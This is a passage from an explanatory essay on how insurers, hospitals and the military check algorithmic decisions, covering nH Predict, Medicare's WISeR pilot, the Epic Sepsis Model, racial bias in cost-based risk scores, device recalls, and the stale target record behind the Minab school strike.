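Appeals were the remaining safeguard, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Van Terheyden did appeal, and another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, the condition the test was meant to detect. Seven months after he had the test, an outside reviewer judged it necessary, and Cigna paid.

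### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Reviewers who sign without a file approve a decision without making it. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group concerns another way this can happen, in which staff knew the patients but allegedly had little freedom to disagree with an estimate.

Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to provide Medicare coverage. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, after a stroke or a broken hip for example, the insurer decides how long to pay for the stay. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need this care, based on earlier patients. In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth. They allege that the insurer relied on these estimates to end coverage, overriding the patients' own doctors. They also allege that managers told staff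 to keep nursing-home stays within 1 percent of the predicted length and disciplined those who missed the target.

If that is true, the target matters more than the model's accuracy, because it would have turned an estimate of what usually happens into a limit on what staff could allow. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so an employee who thought a patient needed two more days could not grant them and stay within the target. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff would have some room, but every extra day for one patient would have to be offset by another leaving early.

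UnitedHealth denies this. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owned naviHealth, as saying that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and is not used to make coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. Both accounts could be partly right. An employee may formally apply Medicare's criteria to every decision while knowing that her manager will compare the result with the tool's estimate. Internal records could help settle the dispute. If staff judged each patient freely, the records should show that stays were often longer or shorter than predicted, and that staff were not penalised for departing from the predictions.

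The plaintiffs also claim that more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, and they use this figure as evidence that the model is usually wrong. It can't support that conclusion, because the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. The reversed denials were probably wrong, but the reversals don't show how many of the 9,980 denials that weren't appealed were also wrong.

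People with the strongest cases have the most reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all denials. But appealing takes energy, and a confused patient with no family nearby may have an excellent case and never appeal. An insurer may also reverse a denial because it has received a document it did not have at first. The same caution applies to the 75 percent reversal rate in a 2018 inspector general's report on Medicare Advantage, which members of Congress cited in a letter described in Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. High reversal rates are a good reason to investigate, and they show that the first decision often did not hold up on review. Estimating how often denials are wrong requires re-examining a random sample of them, including those that nobody appealed.

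No court has yet decided whether nH Predict drove denials. In February 2025 a judge dismissed some of the claims but let others proceed, including one for breach of contract. The plaintiffs argue that their plan documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians, so the outcome may depend on what counts as a decision. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents, granting six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request in full or in part, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The suit was still a proposed class action, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on class certification to September. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add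 a defence based on the rule that courts should not second-guess premiums filed with a regulator (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

The answers to the four questions therefore depend on which account is right. It was foreseeable that some patients would recover more slowly than the average earlier patient. If the alleged target existed, the people who could notice a slow recovery could not act on it, the same harm would recur with other slow-healing patients, and any employee who wanted to keep the job would have behaved similarly. If Optum's account is right, staff applying Medicare's criteria were a working check, and a wrong denial might be an isolated error.

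In October 2024 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on how the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied care after a hospital stay. It found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review. The investigators accused insurers of "substituting judgment about medical necessity with a calculation about financial gain", as quoted in Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*. The denial rates come from company records, but the link to automation is an inference, and the rates alone don't show which denials were wrong.

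### What the new rules require of a person

Regulators and legislators have responded by specifying what a human must do before an insurer refuses care. A federal rule for Medicare Advantage, in force since 2024, requires insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has explained that an insurer cannot end nursing home care based on a predicted length of stay alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, and an Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 go further and specify who must make the decision.

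| Rule | What a person must do before a refusal | What tests how well they do it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Medicare Advantage rule | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise considers the patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes | CMS can audit insurers |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent professional decides, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | The state can inspect the software, and the insurer must periodically review its performance |
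| Arizona's 2026 law | The insurer's medical director reviews each denial individually, uses independent medical judgement and does not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | The law sets no separate test |
| Medicare's WISeR pilot | A licensed clinician reviews the request and confirms that it fails Medicare's criteria | CMS audits accuracy and can reduce the vendor's pay |

These rules describe well what a decision involves. California's law also covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing that a list of codes is not AI. PxDx as Muney described it would break the California and Arizona rules, because nobody considered the patient's history or reviewed the claim individually. However, state insurance laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans or to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

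Enforcement is harder because none of the four rules sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. An insurer can have a doctor open each file for 20 seconds and record that she used independent judgement, and the record will look the same as one from a careful review. California's performance provision applies to the software, which may work as intended while the doctor approves everything it produces. Most of these rules test whether a review took place. Only the pilot attaches a routine financial penalty to wrong answers, and that penalty is small.

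### Medicare's own experiment

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, began in six states in January 2026. It covers 13 kinds of service that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as skin substitutes and steroid injections in the spine. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700 percent in two years. Doctors can ask for approval before treatment (prior authorisation) or face a review before Medicare pays. Six technology companies, one in each state, use AI to help assess the requests.

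The companies earn money from refusals. Under the formula in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a vendor's payment for each qualifying refusal is:

payment = average regional cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount reflects how often Medicare's contractors already refused the service before the pilot. The quality multiplier is 100 percent for a vendor scoring at least 85 out of 100 on CMS's measures, 95 percent for one scoring 60 to 84, and 90 percent below that. If a procedure costs $1,000 on average and the discount is 10 percent, a refusal earns the vendor $225 if it scores at least 85 and $202.50 if it scores below 60, while an approval earns it nothing.

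CMS argues that other safeguards discourage wrong refusals. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* points out that a vendor loses its payment if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the refusal. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like and discuss the case with a clinician, and the vendor bears the cost of each new review. CMS can also withhold payment or expel a vendor. These are real deterrents, but the strongest depends on somebody objecting. If doctors got 60 percent of a vendor's wrong refusals overturned, the vendor would lose an average of $135 per wrong refusal but still earn $90 with a good quality score, before the cost of handling resubmissions. The worst quality score would reduce those earnings by $9, to $81.

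In Texas, the vendor Cohere Health initially approved about 62 percent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 percent after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had not been approved at first. This suggests that they were not simply signing off on the initial results, which is encouraging, but also that the first stage was stopping many requests that met Medicare's criteria.

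The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS and obtained records that are less encouraging. Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. CMS expected answers within three days, but one request waited 83 days. The agency demanded a corrective plan from Virtix over its timeliness, not the accuracy of its AI, as the law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes. Innovaccer, the vendor in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This spared those patients a wrongful refusal, but it also meant that nobody was examining their requests.

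Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country in the first half of 2026. They found that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other listed services by 19.5 percent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The approval requirement probably caused the fall, because services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no real drop, as Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports. The requirement may have reduced care without many wrong refusals, since some doctors may have stopped requesting approval and some patients may have given up. The drop in injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, which is consistent with a difficult launch. Neprash said the study could not determine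 whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

CMS already audits vendors, although House Democrats complained that it had not published comprehensive data and asked when it would share the first audit's findings. To estimate how often vendors wrongly refuse care, CMS could pick 400 refusals at random, including unchallenged ones, and have doctors review the files without knowing what the vendor had decided. If the doctors would have approved 60, the estimated error rate would be 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 19 percent. Publishing that rate beside the number of cases each vendor's clinicians handled in a day would show whether the required human review was catching errors and whether the clinicians had time to catch them.

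## Validation and monitoring: AI tools in hospitals

Validation means testing whether a model performs as claimed for a particular population and purpose. Re-examining a random sample of insurance refusals is one form of it. Hospitals need the same kind of evidence about software that warns when a patient is getting worse, because a nurse responding to an alarm cannot test the software. In a local validation, the hospital tests the model on its own patients, with its own equipment and record-keeping.

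A model that passes validation can still lose accuracy later because patients, data or medical practice change. Researchers call this drift. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a model used by the US Veterans Health Administration, distinguishes slow changes in practice from sudden shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Measuring an alarm on 1,000 patients

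The figures below come from a 2021 test of a sepsis alarm at the University of Michigan's hospital. They are scaled down to 1,000 hospital stays and rounded.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the alarm catches, here 22 of 66, or 33 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of patients without sepsis who set it off, here 159 of 934, or 17 percent. Nurses instead notice the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct, here 22 of 181, or 12 percent. Staff therefore have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

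All three figures depend on the score at which the hospital sets the alarm to sound. The area under the curve doesn't, because the curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. Pairing each of the 66 patients with sepsis with each of the 934 without it makes 61,644 pairs, and the area is the share of those pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis. Guessing at random would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. The Michigan result was 0.63, or about 38,800 pairs.

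This figure is easily mistaken for the share of patients the model classified correctly, which MedCity News (2021) reported as only 63 percent. At the threshold in the table, the model classified 797 of every 1,000 patients correctly. Software that never raised an alert would have classified 934 correctly while missing every patient who had the condition.

The positive predictive value also depends on how common the illness is. On a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the same alarm, with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, would catch about 67 cases and sound falsely for about 136 other patients. A third of its alarms would be right, instead of an eighth. A hospital therefore can't work out how useful an alarm will be from a vendor's figures alone.

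### The Epic Sepsis Model

The alarm in the table was the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems sells software for electronic patient records, which about 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Epic developed the model using data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and released it in 2018. The model repeatedly calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's record, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alarm. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before independent researchers published a large test of it.

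In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, although it raised alarms on 18 percent of all patients. The researchers found an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

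Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the research, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought Epic had chosen a definition of little use to hospitals or patients, but he did not think it had made an error in its analysis.

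Epic disputed the study, telling Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and had skipped the tuning needed before real use. The threshold was a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but more missed cases than the 1,709 in the study, and the area under the curve does not depend on the threshold.

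Epic also pointed out that the model would have flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers had counted the same patients, who had not received antibiotics promptly, but treated the number as a weakness. Both readings are fair. Finding these patients would be valuable, but they were only one in 38 of the 6,971 patients with alarms, and a busy nurse may have stopped responding to alarms long before reaching one of them.

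In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later analysed 77,582 stays at the same hospital to examine what the model was detecting. The area under the curve was 0.87 when they used every score up to the patient's discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to act, for instance by ordering a blood culture.

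Antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. Her suspicion could therefore raise the score, which would then appear on her screen as a warning. Some of the fall in accuracy may instead be due to the record containing less information early in a stay.

According to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. This claim has some support, and even a mediocre predictor can help if the hospital organises a good response to it. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner when the alarm went to both a doctor and a pharmacist.

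### The revised model

Epic began work on a second version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* adds that Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use, in effect acknowledging that one set of weights does not suit every hospital.

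The new version of the sepsis model performs better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis.

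To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed far more cases than it expected, even with a tuned model. Epic also advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, but 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count available. The researchers excluded these patients, so the accuracy figures do not cover them.

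The alarms may also have influenced the test. An alarm can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study identified sepsis partly by those orders, so an alarm could be counted as correct because of the treatment it prompted. The researchers found no change in the hospitals' sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, with scores hidden from clinicians, but the hospitals already depended on the alarms for patient care.

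The three hospitals of Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts did run the new version silently. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used the results to show how much the model's measured performance depends on the method of counting. The usual method takes each patient's highest score, from the hours before onset for those with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. By this method, the area under the curve was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. When the researchers assessed the scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the area fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

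Hospitals often mute an alarm for several hours after it sounds, to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. Tufts tested the version without local tuning, so tuning might improve these figures.

The first version shows most of the signs of a structural failure. The problem was foreseeable, because a model developed in three health systems might do worse in others. Running it silently for a few months would have revealed the problem, but no general rule required this. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), analysing a 2023 survey of US hospitals, found that only 61 percent of those using predictive models had tested their accuracy on their own data. Hundreds of hospitals had not, so the failure was not limited to one careless buyer. There is also evidence of recurrence,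 since more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

The evidence that the model harms patients is weaker than the evidence that it is inaccurate. None of these studies traced a death to the model, and doctors often find sepsis without it, so they may still catch a case it misses. In the study by Kamran and colleagues, signs of treatment appeared before the patient met the formal criteria in 85 percent of sepsis cases.

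### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues described a fault that better testing of the usual kind would not have exposed. The software they studied scores patients to help health systems choose who should join a care-management programme, which offers extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically. The software referred others in roughly the upper half to their doctors, who could enrol them.

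The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and it did this well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but the Black patients were sicker. At the score that brought automatic entry, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. Because the score was based on predicted spending, it underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

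Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The disparity arose even though the software did not use race as an input.

Validating this model against actual costs would not have exposed its fault, however many patients were included. Nor would an attribution, which would have correctly listed past spending among the main reasons for a score. Somebody had to ask why a patient's expected costs should decide whether she gets a nurse before anyone would think to compare the scores with illness. The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. When it worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84 percent.

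Using cost as a measure of need was a structural failure. Research had long shown that Black patients in the United States received less care for the same illness. Doctors could enrol patients with lower scores, but this corrected only a small part of the disparity. Updating one patient's record would not have helped the next patient, and other companies also used cost to measure need because insurers already have the figures. Excluded patients lost extra help, but how much worse they fared is unknown.

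### A model that lost accuracy at Penn

At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, software estimates a cancer patient's chance of dying and prompts the oncologist to discuss what treatment the patient would want near the end of life. According to KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money*, a routine check showed that during the pandemic the model had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Ravi Parikh, who led the 2022 study that reported the decline, said the software had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation, and that some patients may have had unnecessary chemotherapy as a result.

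An oncologist could hardly have noticed a missing prompt, because the screen looks the same when a patient doesn't need one. She would have had to remember the conversation herself, which the prompts were meant to help doctors do. A false alarm is easier to catch because it appears on the screen, where a doctor can disagree with it.

Drift of this size is also hard to detect in a small hospital. Suppose a model used to flag 60 percent of the patients who later died and now flags 53 percent. A hospital that compared 100 deaths from each period would see a difference of at least 7 points about one time in three even if the model's performance had not changed. With 400 deaths from each period, that would happen about one time in twenty. A small hospital may have to pool its results with others or wait years to collect enough cases.

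Nobody planned for the pandemic, but changes in how patients use hospitals are a common cause of drift. Penn's check found the problem, though only after hundreds of missed prompts. If the hospital repeats the check often enough, the next loss of accuracy should do less damage. Parikh believes that many institutions do not routinely monitor their models at all, which would be a much worse failure than Penn's.

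Monitoring takes a lot of staff time. Staff at Stanford spent 115 hours over eight to ten months auditing two models for fairness and reliability. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, told a panel that he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. The evaluations at Michigan and Tufts suggest he was too pessimistic, but both are academic centres with their own researchers.

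### TruDi and the recall figures

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. Reuters reported in 2026 that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change. After the change, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and other incidents, in which at least 10 people were hurt between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these injuries allegedly happened after the system gave a surgeon the wrong position for an instrument.

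Two patients in Texas, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and both are suing. Fernihough alleges in her suit that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool". Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury, and that the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong.

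Integra is right about the limits of the reports. They may be incomplete, the FDA has not confirmed them, and they are not meant to establish causes. The rise from 8 to at least 100 is alarming but, as with the Therac-25 overdoses, no one can calculate a rate without the number of treatments. Lawsuits and publicity can also lead people to report events they would not have reported before.

TruDi therefore can't yet be classed as a structural failure or an isolated error, or even as a failure of AI. A wrong position is a foreseeable danger in any navigation system, so the important unknowns are how the maker tested the new software before release and whether a surgeon had another way to notice the error in time. The court cases may reveal both. The logs from the two operations could also show whether the system displayed a wrong position at all.

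*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Of these recalls, 43 percent came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls.

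The 43 percent is a share of recalls. Only about 3 percent of the devices had a recall in their first year. The researchers also counted each recall once for every device it affected, so one fault in a component shared by five devices would count five times.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company and other factors. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Of those without a clinical study, 7.8 percent were recalled, compared with 2.6 percent of those with one. Their adjusted estimates were much less certain, and because both teams drew on the FDA's list of AI devices, the two results are only partly independent.

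Recalls depend on whether anyone is looking for faults, as well as on the faults themselves. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices studied by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that big companies sell more units, so more customers can find a fault. A faulty device that few hospitals use and nobody monitors may never be recalled.

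### Who has to test

Because of a gap in US regulation, TruDi and the Epic model are treated differently. The FDA reviewed TruDi as a medical device. But most AI devices reach the market after their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the older device may itself have had little rigorous clinical testing.

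Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. Under the agency's 2026 guidance on decision support, a sepsis alarm is a device, and STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that a rival alarm from Bayesian Health has obtained clearance. A hospital may be the first organisation outside the vendor to test decision support that is not regulated as a device. Cleared tools also need local testing, as the different thresholds at Michigan and Emory show.

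From January 2025, a US health department transparency rule required vendors of certified record systems to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, its training data and any external testing. Buyers could therefore see whether a tool had been externally tested, although the rule did not require testing or good results. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on vendors. Without them, hospitals would have to obtain the same information through their contracts, and small hospitals have little bargaining power over their record-system vendors.

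The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, called for more oversight in its report of 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission wants new models to start under close supervision, like learner drivers, and to be given fuller authorisation on the basis of evidence from real use. It also wants devices to be monitored throughout their working lives and the public to be able to look up safety problems.

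The Commission found that the manufacturers of many AI products declare them Class I, the lowest risk category, so little is known about their risks and benefits. Annie, the tool that drafted the false diabetes record in London, was in Class I. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission recommends fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and contracts that state what the manufacturer and the hospital must each do after deployment.

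*When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court*, a November 2026 briefing by the law firm Weightmans, reports that the government backed the recommendations in full. According to the report's official page, a separate response on how to carry them out was to follow. If such a scheme had covered the Epic model in 2018, a few supervised hospitals would probably have discovered its weaknesses before hundreds adopted it. The scheme would have done less about the algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need, unless supervisors had also asked what the algorithm should predict.

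### A trial that tested the removal of a safeguard

The Swedish mammography trial described earlier, MASAI, is a good example of testing first. Software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 got the usual two readings. One radiologist read the rest. For most women, the AI therefore replaced the second human reading, which created a risk that the remaining reader would miss cancers.

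Such cancers tend to appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The researchers made these the trial's main outcome and decided beforehand that a 20 percent increase would count as failure. They published a planned safety analysis of the first 80,000 women before the trial was complete.

Jessie Gommers, Kristina Lång and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the interval includes 1, the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, but an increase of more than 20 percent is unlikely. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and 98.5 percent of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups.

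If a programme run this way misses a tumour, it is much more likely to be an isolated error, because the designers foresaw the danger, measured how often it occurred and had at least one radiologist read every mammogram. But the trial tested one version of the software in one country's screening programme, with its own readers and equipment. A clinic elsewhere would need to validate the software locally, as would a Swedish clinic after a major update.

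Interval cancers are also a slow way to detect drift, because they can take two years to appear. A programme that adopts the method can track quicker signs, such as the share of mammograms that score 10. If that share doubled in the month after a clinic replaced its scanners, staff would have reason to investigate long before any missed cancers were diagnosed.

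## Data behind the output: military targeting and the Minab school strike

A model that has passed every local test can still give a wrong answer if the record it works from is wrong. The formula for Ana's pneumonia score was sound, but her two emergency admissions never reached it. To catch such errors, someone has to examine the data's provenance, meaning where each piece came from, who last checked it, and when.

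### How a ranking inherits an error

Suppose a city uses software to decide which buildings to evacuate first in a flood. The software multiplies the number of people likely to be inside by the expected depth of the water, and ranks 900 buildings by the result. The city's property register lists 12 Mill Lane as a warehouse with two staff, which was correct when a surveyor visited in 2013, but since 2016 it has been a nursery with 60 children. The software ranks it 840th, which is about right for a warehouse. A planner who checks the arithmetic, or tests the software on 50 buildings with correct entries, will find no mistake.

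Combining sources, which engineers call data fusion, may not help if the sources copy from one another. Suppose the software also uses a planning map and a fire service list, and both record 12 Mill Lane as a warehouse. If each source were wrong about one building in ten, independently of the others, all three would be wrong about only one building in 1,000. But if the planning office and the fire service had copied their entries from the register, all three would be wrong about one building in ten, and the planner could not tell this from the sources' agreement.

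Errors also accumulate as the register ages. If 1 percent of buildings change use each year and nobody updates the register, nearly 10 percent of its entries will be wrong after ten years.

With a date beside the entry for 12 Mill Lane, the planner could see that nobody had checked the building since 2013 and send someone to look, even though the date wouldn't show that it is now a nursery. This helps only if she has time and her superiors let her keep the building out of the ranking until she has an answer.

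### The strike and its victims

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The article is a Bloomberg investigation based on anonymous officials, some of them involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The news agency AP reconstructed the day from videos, satellite images and interviews, but could not verify how many munitions struck the school. It found that teachers had heard about the bombing of Tehran that morning and were phoning parents to fetch their children when the explosions came.

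Counts of the dead differ. The best documented comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, which identified 157 victims. AP reports that 123 of them were children aged 13 or younger and 26 were school staff, and that Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites the investigative outlet Drop Site News, which counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports the same figures from Amnesty International.

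Foreign outlets report Iranian state media's figure of 168 differently. AP gives it as the total, while others report 168 children and 14 teachers, which would make 182. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, so nobody outside the country could check the figure at the time.

The Pentagon has published no findings. Most of what outsiders know about how the school became a target comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and CNN. Dozens of outlets have repeated those two accounts, but repetition does not confirm them, as with the copied entries for Mill Lane.

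### How the old record survived

Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, in a single compound. Images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. A commercial image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Yuan (2026), also relaying CNN for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that an image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the yard. The main US military database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility throughout.

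At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the database that military staff use to develop targets. An official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the finding did not reach enough of the agencies and staffs concerned. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

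Reports about the imagery are harder to reconcile. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. An image of that age would date from about 2019, by which time the playground had been visible in commercial images for at least a year. The military's image may have been older than reported, or less detailed. Staff may also have seen the playground and not recognised it because the record had led them to expect a base.

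CNN's sources described a more direct warning, with alerts in both databases that information on Iranian targets was out of date and that staff needed to verify it again before use. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway, for what two of the sources called "expediency". Analysts had been updating mobile and more threatening targets first, and had not reached many of the fixed sites when the war began (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). That order makes sense because a missile launcher can move overnight, but a building's use can also change, and its lower priority for checking did not justify acting on an unchecked record.

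Three further safeguards might have exposed the error. One was "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for the first day of a new campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is still unclear whether anyone at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, asked for it.

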